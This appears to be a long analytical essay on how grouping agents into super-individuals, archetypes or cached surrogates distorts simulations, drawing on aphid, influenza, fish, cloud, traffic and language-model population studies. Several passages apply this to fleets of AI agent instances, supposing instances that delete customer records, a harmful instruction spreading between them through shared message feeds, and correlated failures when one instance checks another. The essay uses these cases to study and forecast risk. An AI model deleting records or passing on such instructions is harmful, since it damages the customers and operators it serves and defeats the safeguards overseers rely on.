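Archetypes depend entirely on the probability estimated for each class. If an act has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the three queries per archetype in the main test by Chopra and colleagues would all miss it with probability

0.999³ ≈ 0.997

The estimate is zero 99.7% of the time, however many members the class has. The rest of the time it is at least one third, which is more than 300 times too high. For the million agents and their 1-in-100,000 deletions, the simulation would almost always show no deletions, but about 3 times in 100,000 it would show roughly 333,000 a day.

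Querying each archetype more times makes rare acts easier to catch, but only slowly. Chopra and colleagues also tried one and six queries per archetype, and the results from GPT-3.5, the older of their two models, improved considerably with more queries. But they were asking whether people would go to work, which is a common act. Six queries would still miss a 1-in-1,000 act 99.4% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an act with probability p at least once, a modeller needs about 3/p queries, which is 3,000 for a 1-in-1,000 act and 300,000 for the deletions.

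Pooling queries from different archetypes is sensible if the act is unrelated to the traits that separate them. Chopra and colleagues needed only 400 queries to give each of the 8.4 million New Yorkers one decision. Even pooled, those 400 queries would miss a 1-in-1,000 act about two times in three.

Three queries without a deletion are weak evidence. If the true probability of deletion were 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. A modeller can replace the zero with a small positive number, but the choice of that number then determines the result. Laplace's rule, a standard remedy, adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count, which turns zero out of three into one out of five. With that estimate, the simulated agents would delete 200,000 customers' records a day.

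### How a majority rule removes minorities

With prototypes, a rare act can be lost even when the queries have found it. Suppose each unqueried agent takes the majority answer of its five nearest prototypes, and the prototypes reply independently. If 30% of agents would choose some option, only 16% of the unqueried agents are assigned it. A true share of 10% becomes 0.9%, and a true share of 1% becomes about 0.001%. An unqueried agent is assigned a deletion only if at least three of its five prototypes delete records on the same day, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion.

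Zheng and colleagues deal with part of this problem by recording each answer's share as well as the leading answers they carry forward. In this second record, an agent with one deleting prototype out of five equally close ones counts as one fifth of a deletion. They use this record, with a further correction, to report how opinion is distributed.

The shares preserve the minority in the reported total, but this involves some weighting. If the deleting prototype is one of the five for a hundred other agents, its single act counts as 21 deletions. Most of these deletions never appear in the agents' prompts, which come from the leading answers. A report could therefore show ten deletions a day in a simulated population whose members behave as though there had been almost none.

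Zheng and colleagues also query some agents directly in every round, choosing those whose profiles are furthest from the typical one. This helps keep people with unusual traits represented, although they do not claim that it finds every minority opinion. It would do little for the million agents here, because they all have the same small probability of deleting records, and the one that does so on a given day looks like all the others beforehand.

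### When copies really do act together

So far we have assumed that the agents act independently. Now suppose they are copies of one model, organised in 1,000 teams of 1,000, and the members of each team read the same message feed. About once in 100,000 days, each team's feed contains a message that leads every copy in the team to delete records. Nothing else causes deletions.

Each agent still deletes records with probability 1 in 100,000 a day, but all 1,000 agents on a team now act together. Using 1,000 super-individuals of weight 1,000, one for each team, therefore gives exactly the right results. Nothing happens on 99% of days, and on the rest at least 1,000 agents act at once. A simulation with a million separate draws gives the wrong results. It shows ten deletions a day, which the response team can always handle, when in fact deletions would overwhelm the team on three or four days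 a year.

The general formula for the variance covers both cases. Let r be the correlation between the acts of two agents, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act together. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1−p), and N(N−1) covariances, which average r·p(1−p). So

variance = Np(1−p) · [1 + (N−1)r]

A weight of w multiplies the variance by w. Setting the bracket equal to w gives

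r = (w−1) / (N−1)

Choosing a weight therefore means assuming some level of correlation between agents' decisions, whether or not the modeller intended to. In a population of a million, a weight of 1 implies no correlation, a weight of 1,000 implies an average correlation of about 0.001, and a weight of a million implies a correlation of 1, because one simulated agent decides for everybody.

A correlation of r = 0.001 is enough to raise the standard deviation from 3 to 100, because the formula multiplies the correlation by almost a million. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would raise it to 32. Such small correlations are very hard to measure directly, because even with r = 0.001, two agents picked at random would both delete records on the same day only about once in 100 million days.

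Archetypes also have a hidden correlation. Although their members draw separately, they share the same estimate, so any overestimate affects them all. Across many simulations that each make a fresh estimate, the correlation between two members of a class is exactly 1/M, where M is the number of queries. With three queries, the correlation is one third, and the standard deviation in the million-agent example, treated as a single class, would be about 1,800.

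### What separate draws leave out

Most real populations probably lie between the two extremes, with some acts being individual slips and others having a shared cause. Suppose the million agents make an average of five independent deletions a day, and once in 400 days a shared trigger causes 2,000 more. The mean is then ten deletions a day, the standard deviation is about 100 and the average correlation is about 0.001, as in the simulation with 1,000 super-individuals. But at least one deletion occurs on 99.3% of days, compared with 1% in the simulation, and an overloaded day occurs once in 400 days instead of once in 100.

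So even a modeller who knows the correct correlation cannot infer from it how the acts are distributed. No single weight reproduces this population, but a simulation can if it draws the shared trigger once for all agents and the individual slips separately for each agent. To build that simulation, the modeller has to know that the trigger exists.

Correlation matters just as much for safeguards in which one instance checks another. Suppose a firm has a second instance approve every payment, and each instance makes a mistake on one payment in 1,000. With separate draws, both fail together on one payment in a million. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the probability is

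p² + r·p(1−p) ≈ 0.0003

or about one payment in 3,300. The simulation with separate draws would understate this joint failure by a factor of 300.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary work by two Federal Reserve economists, apply the same reasoning to fleets of agents that share a foundation model. In their basic model, each agent causes some harm of its own, with mean μ, and a common shock of size S hits the whole fleet with probability q. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. If that means the worst 1%, and q is no more than 1%, then as the fleet grows the expected shortfall per agent approaches

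S·q / 0.01 + μ

The shared part does not depend on the size of the fleet, so adding agents does not dilute the shock. With a shock of $1,000 per agent and a probability of 1 in 1,000, the shared part comes to $100 per agent. If the simulation gave every agent its own separate shock of the same size and probability, the figure would approach $1.

They also simulated a fleet of 256 agents handling customer operations and calculated the reserve needed to cover losses at the 99% level. The reserve was $2,245 for a single agent and $153 per agent in a fleet of independent agents. When the agents in the fleet shared a base model, it was $782 per agent, about five times the independent figure. The parameters are illustrative, so the factor of five is not an estimate for any real fleet. The factor depends on how strongly the agents' failures are correlated, which researchers have to measure. Agents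 can also become correlated by influencing one another.

Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between agents in their simulation from 0.55 to 0.80 and checked the harm from single customer sessions against the limits they had set. The harm stayed within every limit, because correlation changes how often agents fail together without changing any agent's own record. An operator who has tested instances only one at a time therefore has no evidence for choosing between a weight of 1 and a weight of 1,000.

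## What did ecologists and epidemiologists find when they compared grouped and individual models?

The calculations about deleted records held each agent's probability of acting fixed. In an ecosystem or an epidemic, that probability depends on the agent's surroundings, which the other agents keep changing. This makes the error from grouping hard to calculate by hand, so some modellers have run grouped and individual versions of the same simulation and compared the results.

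DeAngelis and colleagues proposed super-individuals in 1995 as an improvement on simulating fewer animals. They argued that simulating fewer loses variation, makes the population fluctuate irregularly and makes the results depend too heavily on the random numbers. Varying the number of animals each super-individual represents would also show whether differences between individuals affected a pattern. They applied the method to a generic model of animals of different sizes and to a detailed model of how many young striped bass join the population.

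They also claimed that modellers could save as much computing as they liked without changing the rest of the model. The savings are real, but ecologists found problems with leaving the rest of the model unchanged once they gave the animals locations.

### Aphids on a grid

Parry and Evans simplified a model of aphids spreading across farmland and ran it both with individual aphids and with super-individuals. The landscape was a uniform grid of 50 by 50 cells, each 25 metres across, with a steady westerly wind. The aphids began as winged adults in the central cell, moved at random from cell to cell and reproduced without mating. Parry and Evans started with populations of 10 to 500,000 aphids and ran each setting thirty times. They tracked the density in the central cell over time and mapped the average density of every cell after 2, 20 and 40 days.

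The aphids affected one another only through crowding. With D aphids per plant, the share of newborns that would grow wings was

0.002 + 0.991 / (1 + e^(−0.076·(D − 67.416)))

which is 1.4% at 10 aphids per plant and 92% at 100. Parry and Evans had to rewrite the model so that D counted real aphids and not super-individuals, so the method did require some changes to the model.

Parry and Evans grouped aphids of the same age and type in the same cell into super-individuals with weights from 10 to 10,000. A death could either lower a super-individual's weight or remove the whole super-individual, and all their tests used the second method. They also considered lowering the weights and merging super-individuals that had lost more than half their members, but this would have combined aphids of different ages and put some in the wrong place.

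Only one combination, 10,000 aphids in 1,000 super-individuals of weight 10, kept the density in the central cell within the individual model's 95% confidence limits for the whole run. At higher weights, the second peak in the 10,000-aphid population came too early and was too low. Populations of fewer than 10,000 were much too sparse even at a weight of 10. A thousand aphids at that weight form only 100 super-individuals, so a weight that works for a large population can be too high for a small one.

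The confidence limits are a strict test for the largest populations, because thirty runs of a large population usually give similar results, which makes the limits narrow. Judging by percentage error instead, Parry and Evans thought low weights might be acceptable for 10,000 aphids or more.

But even the combination that passed the test of density over time produced the wrong spatial distribution. The super-individuals occupied fewer cells than the individual aphids did, and those cells were closer to the starting point. A modeller who checked only the density curve would have accepted the simulation.

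Parry and Evans mainly blame the death rule, which removes a whole block of aphids from a cell at once. One of their observations suggests that movement matters too. The map for ten super-individuals looked like the map for ten aphids, except that each occupied cell held more aphids. Ten blocks can occupy at most ten cells at a time, while 10,000 aphids could occupy all 2,500. Until the aphids reproduce, even a map averaged over thirty runs can show aphids in at most 300 cells. Lowering a block's weight after each death would not help, because the survivors would still move together. Parry and Evans recommended trying the other death rules but did not run them, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

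Errors in where aphids are placed can also change how the population develops. Blocks of aphids make some cells too crowded and leave others too empty. Because the chance of being born with wings depends steeply on crowding, both kinds of cell produce the wrong proportion of winged aphids, which is another case of the curvature bias. Further tests that Parry and Evans cite found similar total density across the region in the grouped and individual models, but total density was the measure least able to reveal these errors.

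The grouped model made these errors but ran 100 to 300 times as fast as the individual model, with weights of 10 to 100 and populations of 100,000 to 500,000. The speedup could exceed the weight because run time grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. A simulation that makes one language-model call per agent per step would run only 10 times as fast with a weight of 10.

Parry and Evans also tried keeping every aphid and dividing the work among up to 25 computers. Each computer held some of the aphids and a copy of the whole landscape. A control computer added up the densities and sent the totals back to the others. An aphid reacts to density and not to particular neighbours, so the computers didn't need to share anything else about their aphids. The results differed from the original only by chance, because every aphid and rule was kept. Passing messages made two computers slower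 than one, but Parry and Evans estimated that 25 could hold about 100 million aphids, compared with 7.5 million on one. Language-model calls can also run in parallel, which shortens the wait, but the modeller still pays for all N × T calls.

### Averaging people into regions

Grouping also went wrong in an epidemic model that had no blocks of individuals moving and dying together, so such blocks can't be the whole explanation. Zachreson, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease*, started from a simulation of pandemic influenza among about 23 million individual Australians, who lived in households, went to school or worked in groups of ten. From this they built a metapopulation model, which divides the country into regions and treats everyone in a region as interchangeable. Infection spread between regions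 according to the commuting patterns in the individual-level model.

To make the comparison fair, they matched the models so that an early case infected 2.23 other people on average, the epidemic initially grew at the same rate, and infected travellers arrived near the same airports. The two curves were almost identical for the first month but had clearly separated by about day 40, when there were already more than 100,000 new cases a day. From then on, the epidemic in the grouped model moved too fast, peaked much too high and ended too early.

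Zachreson and colleagues trace the difference to two properties that the averaging removed. One is that an infection quickly runs out of susceptible people nearby. Suppose two members of a family of four have influenza. Each lives with three people, but one of the three is already infected. In the grouped model, the same two people mix with the whole region, where almost everyone is still susceptible. The infection keeps spreading at nearly full speed there, while in the individual-level model it would slow as fewer relatives and classmates were left to infect.

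The other lost property is that the people with the most contacts travel the least. Schoolchildren have many contacts through which influenza can pass, but they stay near home. Adults commute further and have fewer such contacts. Take a region in which a quarter of the residents are children with 20 contacts a day, all of them local. The rest are adults with 4 contacts a day, and half of the adults commute to another region and have all their contacts there. These figures are invented, but they show the size that the error can reach. The true number of contacts outside the region is

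0.75 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 per resident

The average resident has 8 contacts a day and a 37.5% chance of commuting, which gives

0.375 × 8 = 3 per resident

The model's average resident travels like an adult and mixes partly like a child, so infection between regions is twice as high as it should be. The same kind of error occurs whenever a model multiplies the averages of two correlated traits.

Zachreson and colleagues brought the grouped model's results close to the individual model's with two corrections. They multiplied transmission in each region by S^λ, where S is the share of residents still susceptible. With λ = 0.6, this cuts transmission by a further third once half the region has been infected. They also kept a fraction σ of commuters in their home region. With σ = 0.9, the grouped model reproduced the height of the peak, the variation between runs and the two waves, first in the large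 cities and later elsewhere, though the peak still came slightly late.

Part of the σ of 0.9 comes from the daily timetable in the individual-level model. People spend half of each day in their home region, and about 45% of them have no contacts during the daytime half. Zachreson and colleagues calculate that this timetable alone would justify a σ of about 0.645. They attribute the rest to the difference between children and adults, which is plausible, but they did not isolate that effect in a separate experiment.

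A forecaster could not use early case numbers to estimate the size of the commuting correction, because the correction changes the national curve only after the first peak. Zachreson and colleagues could choose the right value because they already had results from the full individual-level model that the grouped model was meant to replace.

An earlier comparison for Italy, which used different models, found an error in the same direction, with the metapopulation model producing too many infections. The gap was largest among people over 60, whose households and working habits differ most from the average, and it was larger for more infectious diseases.

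### Groups that keep some of their differences

Modellers can try to keep the differences that matter and average away the others. The super-agents in *Unraveling the Geography of Infection Spread*, for example, keep a separate medical status for each member. That model also takes the number of people in each shop or school from mobile-phone data instead of counting simulated visitors, because using fewer agents would otherwise make every building emptier and slow the infection.

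This corrects the mixing inside a building, but the members of a super-agent still arrive there at the same time. *Unraveling the Geography of Infection Spread* tests the consequences in Santa Fe, Seattle and Chicago by measuring the number and length of visits and the chance that two agents overlap. It applies these measures only to the most visited places, because less popular ones have too few visits for reliable statistics. That is sensible for a study of ordinary mobility, but it leaves out the places where group arrivals would make the most difference. The paper also warns that, with too few super-agents, some demographic groups would have no representative in some neighbourhoods.

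The choice of neighbourhoods also mattered. Areas based on street travel times to places residents use worked better than standard census areas. This fits the influenza result, since people in the same census area may have quite different contacts.

Wilsdorf, Pierce and colleagues (2019), in *Round-based Super-Individuals*, tried grouping individuals only part of the time. Their simulation of a fish habitat, simplified from a model of Baltic cod, began with 100 fish. It alternated between simulating each fish separately and merging fish of the same sex and similar mass into groups. After each grouped phase, the program drew a new set of individual fish from probability distributions that described the groups.

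The simulation ran about 1.5 times as fast as the individual version when its two phases were equally long, and 2.4 to 3 times as fast when the grouped phase was five times as long as the other. Wilsdorf and colleagues ran each configuration 35 times and compared histograms of the fish at the end of the runs. The overall distributions of mass and health looked similar, but the data became sparser as the grouped phase lengthened, especially for heavy fish in poor health.

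They do not explain this loss, but the way they redraw the fish may contribute. They describe each continuous trait by a normal distribution whose variance equals the width of its interval. For a mass class 100 units wide, that gives a standard deviation of 10, whereas fish spread evenly across the class would have one of about 29. If the program follows this rule literally, each round of merging moves the fish closer to the middle of their class. The groups also ignored health, so a sick fish shared a group with healthy fish of the same size. Grouping made the model at most three times faster, which is a small gain given the loss of the unusual fish, although larger populations might gain more.

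Agents with similar traits do not always behave similarly. Giabbanelli and Beerman (2024), in *Accelerating Hybrid Agent-Based Models and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, instead group agents by their decision rules, represented as networks of concepts that strengthen or weaken one another. Their method finds clusters of connected agents with similar networks and keeps one median agent from each cluster. They report that the simplified models remained accurate in their case studies, but this result must depend on how the modeller measures similarity. One measure they include compares only the number of concepts, so two agents with equally many concepts and opposite rules would count as identical. The median agent is also a poor guide to what the most unusual member of its cluster would do.

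### Rain from one droplet in a million

Unusual individuals were part of the result in the influenza and fish models, and in a warm cloud they may determine when rain begins. Droplets have to collide and merge many times before they are heavy enough to fall. According to the "lucky droplet" explanation, a few get ahead of the others and then grow faster and faster as they sweep up smaller ones.

*Effects of correlated collisions and intermittency on the growth of lucky droplets* (2026) sets its threshold at the point when one droplet in a million has had more than 100 collisions. The cloud contains 200 million droplets per cubic metre, so about 200 in each cubic metre would be "lucky" at that point. With turbulence fixed at its average strength, the model reached the threshold after about 350 seconds. When the strength fluctuated, as it does in real clouds, the model took about 230 seconds.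 Using the average strength therefore made the result about two minutes too late, even though the average itself was correct. This is a simplified model with chosen parameters, and the exact difference would vary in other clouds.

That experiment compares average turbulence with fluctuating turbulence and contains no super-droplets, but it does show how fine a super-droplet model may need to be. Suppose a model represents a cloud with 10,000 super-droplets of equal weight. If one real droplet in a million is lucky, the simulation contains an average of 0.01 lucky super-droplets. The first to appear would represent one droplet in 10,000, a hundred times the one-in-a-million threshold. Rain would usually begin too late, and then with far too many large drops at once.

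In the *Super-Droplet Method for the Numerical Simulation of Clouds and Precipitation*, each super-droplet has its own weight, which can change during the run. The modeller could therefore give the important droplets low weights and save computing on the rest. This would work if lucky droplets form on unusually large particles, as one proposal holds, because the modeller could identify those particles before the run. But *Condensational and collisional growth of cloud droplets in a turbulent environment* suggests that lucky droplets can also arise from chance fluctuations in humidity. Those droplets start out like any other, so the modeller doesn't know which ones to give a low weight.

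### One car for ten

Traffic modellers have the most experience with simulating a small sample in place of a city. Many use MATSim, a program in which simulated travellers repeat the same day and adjust their routes and departure times until nobody can do better by changing. If the simulation contains 10% of the drivers, each car represents ten, so the modeller has to scale down the roads. The number of cars that can leave a street per hour falls to 10%, but the space for queues falls only to 0.1^0.75, or about 18%, because queues would otherwise block the network too easily. A street with room for eight cars therefore keeps room for about 1.4 instead of the 0.8 that proportional scaling would give.

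Ben-Dor, Ben-Elia and Benenson (2021), in *Population downscaling in multi-agent transportation simulations*, simulated 168,220 drivers on the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and then samples down to 1%, with ten runs at each size. Samples of 25% or more preserved all the major traffic statistics. Between 10% and 25%, some statistics became unstable, and at 10% or less they could be far from those of the full model. Of the 31 earlier MATSim applications the paper lists, 25 had used only samples of 10% or less. In most, the sample size was chosen to save computing time or because it was customary.

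The 25% threshold may be too low or too high for another city. Ben-Dor and colleagues had copied each of 84,110 travellers once to create more congestion, so every daily plan appeared twice in the full population. A sample from a population without duplicates might lose more. But in tests in Munich, samples as small as 5% preserved the distribution of travel times.

Three of 100 runs with reduced samples settled at average traveller scores far from those of the other runs, and Ben-Dor and colleagues replaced them with new runs. None of the ten full-size runs had such an unusual outcome, but if the full model had the same 3% chance of one, ten runs would miss it about three times in four. The comparison is informative about ordinary traffic but gives little evidence about whether sampling makes unusual outcomes more or less common.

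Their review also includes a case where the total was correct but the results for individuals were wrong. In a simulation of Baoding, China, reducing the sample from 20% to 5% or 1% made the average journey 30% longer, but the city-wide ratio of traffic to road capacity stayed the same.

Calibration can hide this kind of error. *A validated multi-agent simulation test bed to evaluate congestion pricing policies* (2020) simulates New York with a 4% sample, about 320,000 agents, and adjusts road and public transport capacities so that the results match observed traffic. The adjustment is reasonable because capacities do not scale in simple proportion to the population. But the adjusted capacities also compensate for some of the sampling error, so they may be wrong once a new road charge changes who drives and when. An average agent tuned to match observed data may likewise be wrong when conditions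 change.

Traffic jams depend mostly on flow capacity, the number of cars a road can carry in a given time, which helps explain why samples work as well as they do. *Uncertainties of Sub-Scaled Supply and Demand in Agent-Based Mobility Simulations* reports this finding from 6,105 simulated weekdays in Switzerland, with samples from 1% to 100%. Flow capacity influenced traffic more than the spatial layout of the network did.

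Shared rides are harder to simulate with a sample, because they require two passengers with compatible journeys. A 10% sample contains only 1% of the possible pairs, and adjusting the roads cannot restore the rest. In a simulation of Munich, Kuehnel, Rewald and colleagues avoid this problem by including every ride-pooling trip and reducing only the number of car trips. This design simulates all the agents whose particular encounters matter and samples those that only add to traffic.

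### Which errors would AI agents share?

The safe limits in these studies are specific to the models that produced them. A weight of 10 worked for one density curve of 10,000 aphids, and a 25% sample worked for drivers in Sioux Falls, but neither number is a guide to a fleet of AI agents. The mechanisms are more useful, as long as they have counterparts in the fleet.

Each AI agent instance works in particular channels, files and customer accounts. If a super-individual of weight 100 posts in one channel, the other channels its members would have used stay empty. The record of which instances touched which systems is then wrong in the same way as the aphid map, and a correct total number of messages would not reveal the error. If the instances all work on separate tasks and never interact, the error affects only the record and cannot spread.

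Block mortality is accurate when instances stop together. If an operator revokes a password that 100 instances share, all of them lose access at once, so the model should remove the whole super-individual. If instances crash one at a time, block mortality is wrong for the same reason as with aphids. Crowding matters where instances share a limited resource, such as a queue for human approval. A modeller who simulates a tenth of the instances must then reduce the queue's capacity, but as in traffic models, cutting it to a tenth may not be right.

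The influenza errors don't depend on geography or weights, so they are the most likely to carry over to AI agents. Suppose a harmful instruction spreads between instances that work in small teams. Once it has reached most of a team, further messages within the team mostly reach instances that are already affected, so a model that assumes the whole fleet mixes evenly would overstate the peak. This holds only if an affected instance cannot be affected again. If each repeat of the message triggers another harmful act, there is no depletion, and correcting for it would make the forecast too low.

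The mistake about children and adults would recur in a fleet where most instances exchange many messages within their team and a few coordinators send occasional messages between teams. Averaging the two kinds produces an agent that sends many messages and sends them between teams, so the simulated instruction would cross between teams too easily. Before grouping instances, an operator can check the message logs to see whether those that send the most messages also send them furthest.

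## How do simulations built on language models cut the number of agents they query?

Calls to the model make up most of the cost of a simulation built on language models. Designers can therefore keep every agent, with its own contacts and health or opinions, and reduce only the number of calls. The agents don't have to move or die in blocks, as the aphids did. But the simulation needs another way to supply decisions for the agents it doesn't query.

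### One probability for each kind of New Yorker

Chopra and colleagues used AgentTorch to simulate New York with 8.4 million residents whose ages, incomes and households follow census data. At each step, the program generates a prompt containing a resident's gender, age, location and income, the number of new COVID-19 cases nearby, the time since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment. The language model must then answer yes or no to whether the resident will stay at home and whether they will work.

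Many residents share a prompt, because the census data give ages and incomes in bands and everyone is in the same month of the pandemic. Each distinct prompt defines an archetype, and the program sends that prompt M times to estimate the probability of a "yes". *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025), a follow-up by the lead developer, says each step takes K × A × M queries for K archetypes and A decisions, whatever the size of the population. With M = 3, the roughly 400 queries for one weekly decision about work imply about 130 archetypes, or one for every 63,000 inhabitants. The program can't send the queries in advance, because next week's prompts contain the case numbers that this week's decisions produce.

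Chopra and colleagues first checked the simulated decisions about whether to work against official labour-force participation figures from December 2020 to March 2021. The correlation was positive in three of the city's five boroughs, home to about five million people. It rose as the prompts included more information about the disease and the stimulus payments, so the model was probably using it. But three boroughs out of five is weak evidence, because at least three would be positive half the time if each borough's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative.

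The second test compared forecasts made with archetypes to forecasts made with a scaled-up sample of 300 people. Chopra and colleagues tuned three parameters of each model to data from December 2020 to April 2021, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and unemployment for 80. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Design | Simulated people | Queries per step | Unemployment error | Infection error |
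|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 300 | 24.6 | 95 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 0 | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Individually queried agents, scaled up | 300 | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Squaring the errors exaggerates the differences between the two methods. The typical error of the scaled-up sample was about 6.7 times that of the archetypes for infections and 1.5 times for unemployment.

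The scaled-up sample was also at a severe disadvantage, because each simulated infection counted as 28,000 in the forecast and a sample that small contains almost none of its members' real contacts. The benchmark was public data, so the test can't show how much accuracy archetypes lose compared with querying every agent. A simulated town of 10,000 people would have been small enough to run with both methods. Itkin's more favourable finding on averaging within archetypes doesn't provide this comparison, since it is based on fitted responses.

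Tuning the three parameters may have hidden part of the error from grouping, as in the traffic models. The language model may also have learned about these months of the pandemic from its training data, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge. Even when a simulation matches the totals well, it can get individual behavior wrong, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found when comparing language-model agents with people in repeated cooperation games on networks.

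The experiments date from 2024 and mostly used GPT-3.5. GPT-4o, the newer model at the time, did better when each archetype received few queries. The sizes of the errors could well be different with current models.

### Households and habits

Simulations that use archetypes draw each person's decision separately, but people who live together often decide together. Chopra lists this as an open problem. During the pandemic, for example, households decided together when to isolate or get vaccinated and how to spend their stimulus payments.

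Suppose each member of a four-person household isolates with probability 0.5. If they decide together, the whole family stays home in half of all households. If they decide independently, the whole family stays home in only one household in 16. The average number of people isolating is the same, but at least one person goes out and can bring the virus home in 94% of households instead of 50%.

A modeller could query whole households instead of individuals, but there would be many more kinds to query. With 130 kinds of person, there are 8,515 kinds of couple, though many would be rare, and larger families allow even more combinations.

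Drawing each person's behavior separately every week also loses lasting differences between individuals. Suppose 10% of the people in an archetype never isolate and the rest always do. Any number of queries could at best reveal that 10% go out in a given week. The simulation then redraws the 10% every week, so after ten weeks 65% of the group have gone out at least once, when the true figure is still 10%. Chopra is right that archetypes preserve variety within a group, but in this example the differences between individuals don't persist from one week to the next. The simulated virus therefore spreads among many people who occasionally go out instead of a few who always do.

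Whether this matters for AI agents depends on memory. Instances with the same prompt and no memory are interchangeable, so a fresh draw at each step is correct. An instance that keeps notes on its earlier work can develop something like a habit. Instances that take orders from a shared planner resemble a household, so the modeller should draw the planner's decision once for all of them.

### A billion agents and a lookup table

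Light Society, Guan and colleagues' general system for very large simulations, reduces calls to the language model in several ways. A cache stores the model's replies and reuses them when the same prompt, or a nearly identical one, comes up again. Surrogates trained on the model's answers handle routine decisions. A router sends each request to the language model, a surrogate or a table of precomputed answers.

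A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but a cache gives every agent with that prompt the first answer. If that answer is one the model would give only once in a hundred times, every later agent with the same prompt repeats it until the entry expires. The router doesn't prevent this, because it can send all requests to the language model, all to the surrogate, or a mixture in set proportions, so an unusual request is no more likely to reach the full model than an ordinary one.

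The billion-agent simulation made no language-model calls while it ran. Guan and colleagues first had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash play out about 400,000 encounters for each topic. In an encounter, an influencer with a certain profile and opinion talks to a target with another profile and opinion. The model decides whether the target ends up agreeing, disagreeing or neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". A small neural network learned to predict the outcome. Guan and colleagues then ran it on every combination of 10,000 influencer profiles, 10,000 target profiles and three opinions for each side, and stored the results in a table with

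10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million entries.

During the simulation, each encounter takes a single lookup.

The billion agents therefore fall into only 30,000 kinds, because about 100,000 agents share each profile and each agent holds one of three opinions. Agents of the same kind differ only in their connections. The language model simulated about one encounter for every 2,250 entries in the table, and the neural network inferred the rest.

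The table also removes chance, because each entry holds only one outcome. Suppose that in some encounter the language model would leave the target's opinion unchanged 70% of the time and move it to neutral 30% of the time. If the network has learned this correctly, the table entry is "unchanged", and every agent in that situation keeps its opinion. Rare changes are the most likely to be lost. Guan and colleagues found that agents seldom jumped straight from agreeing to disagreeing. If such a jump had a 2% chance in every encounter with an agreeing target, it would never be the most likely outcome, so it would not appear in the table even though the training data would contain thousands of examples.

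A surrogate that draws its answers at random could preserve these jumps. Guan and colleagues trained a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to do this and call the approach promising, but they used the neural network for the billion-agent run.

### What Guan and colleagues checked

They compared five kinds of surrogate with the language model on single encounters, using macro F1, a score that weights the three opinions equally and is 1 when every prediction is correct. All five scored between 0.75 and 0.77 on the unemployment statement. But the share of encounters in which the target changed opinion differed from the language model's by 8.6 percentage points for the neural network and 19.4 points for the simplest surrogate.

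The version with the best score can produce a less accurate total than a lower-scoring version. On a statement about building a city on Mars, the neural network reached its highest score, 0.843, with a gap of 7.1 points in the share of changed minds. After three more rounds of training, the score was 0.835 and the gap was 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues therefore shortlisted versions by score and then chose the one with the smallest gap.

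The direct comparison for whole populations used 10,000 agents, one hundred-thousandth of the headline population. The surrogate made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions, so the 0% version was a full reference run. The curves of opinion over time had nearly the same turning points in all five versions. This is good evidence that the surrogate reproduces broad movements of opinion at that scale, but it doesn't show that the same individuals changed their minds in each version.

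Guan and colleagues tested the consistency of the billion-agent simulation by repeating it five times. The share of agents holding each opinion varied by at most 0.006% of its average. Chance alone would produce about as much variation, since the shares would vary by 0.005% if 800 million independent agents were split evenly between three opinions. This consistency is no evidence of accuracy, because a surrogate that makes agents change their opinions too rarely will do so in every run.

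A simulation of a million agents that sent half of its encounters to the language model varied by up to 0.34%. Guan and colleagues attribute the increase in variation to the randomness of the model's replies. But a population a thousand times smaller would vary about 32 times as much anyway, which could explain most of the increase. They didn't run a million-agent simulation in which the language model made every decision, so this test doesn't measure aggregation error either.

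The number of connections per agent may matter more than the number of agents. In a separate experiment with 1,000 agents and live calls to a language model, networks with an average of six or fewer connections per agent ended with 35% to 39% sceptics. Networks with an average of about 54, including part of the real network from the streaming site Twitch, ended with 49% to 64%. The billion-agent network has at most about six connections per agent. The two experiments used different rules, so these percentages don't apply to the billion-agent simulation. Still, making a sparse network larger would not show what happens in a dense one.

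### One reply for a whole cluster

Xu and colleagues keep the language model in use throughout the run, querying one agent per cluster. Their program, TopoSim, defines the distance between agents i and j as

d(i, j) = max( position gap / ε₁, opinion gap / ε₂, resistance gap / ε₃, exposure gap / ε₄ )

where resistance means resistance to persuasion, exposure is the mix of opinions an agent has just heard, and the modeller sets the four tolerances ε. Agents can share a cluster only if every pair in it has a distance of 1 or less. Because the formula takes the largest of the four terms, two agents with a big difference in opinion stay apart even if they match in everything else. The program then queries the most central agent in the cluster and gives its new opinion to the rest.

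Xu and colleagues report the savings in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Token savings do not exactly match savings in calls, because some prompts are longer than others.

| Simulation | Agents | Rounds | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoChamberSim, a model of polarisation | 50 | 30 | 43.0% |
| EchoChamberSim | 500 | 10 | 77.3% |
| OASIS, the social-media simulation | 196 | 80 | 91.7% to 93.4% |

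The cost falls to just over half the original in the smallest case and to about a fifteenth in the best one. In EchoChamberSim, the larger population has more near-duplicates. The OASIS agents have long profiles, so each prompt the program skips saves more text.

Unlike the New York test, these tests include a full reference run with the same language model. Measures of polarisation, disagreement and clustering mostly stayed within about 0.1 of the full run, a small difference compared with how much polarisation and disagreement changed. Individual agents matched less well. Only 32% of agents in the population of 50 and 54% in the population of 500 had exactly the same opinions as in the full run. Three quarters had an average error below about two thirds of an opinion level, but some of the others were much further off.

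Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, another 2024 model, at a setting that makes its replies partly random, so part of this mismatch may not come from clustering. Two full runs would also disagree about some agents, and only the disagreement beyond that is error from clustering.

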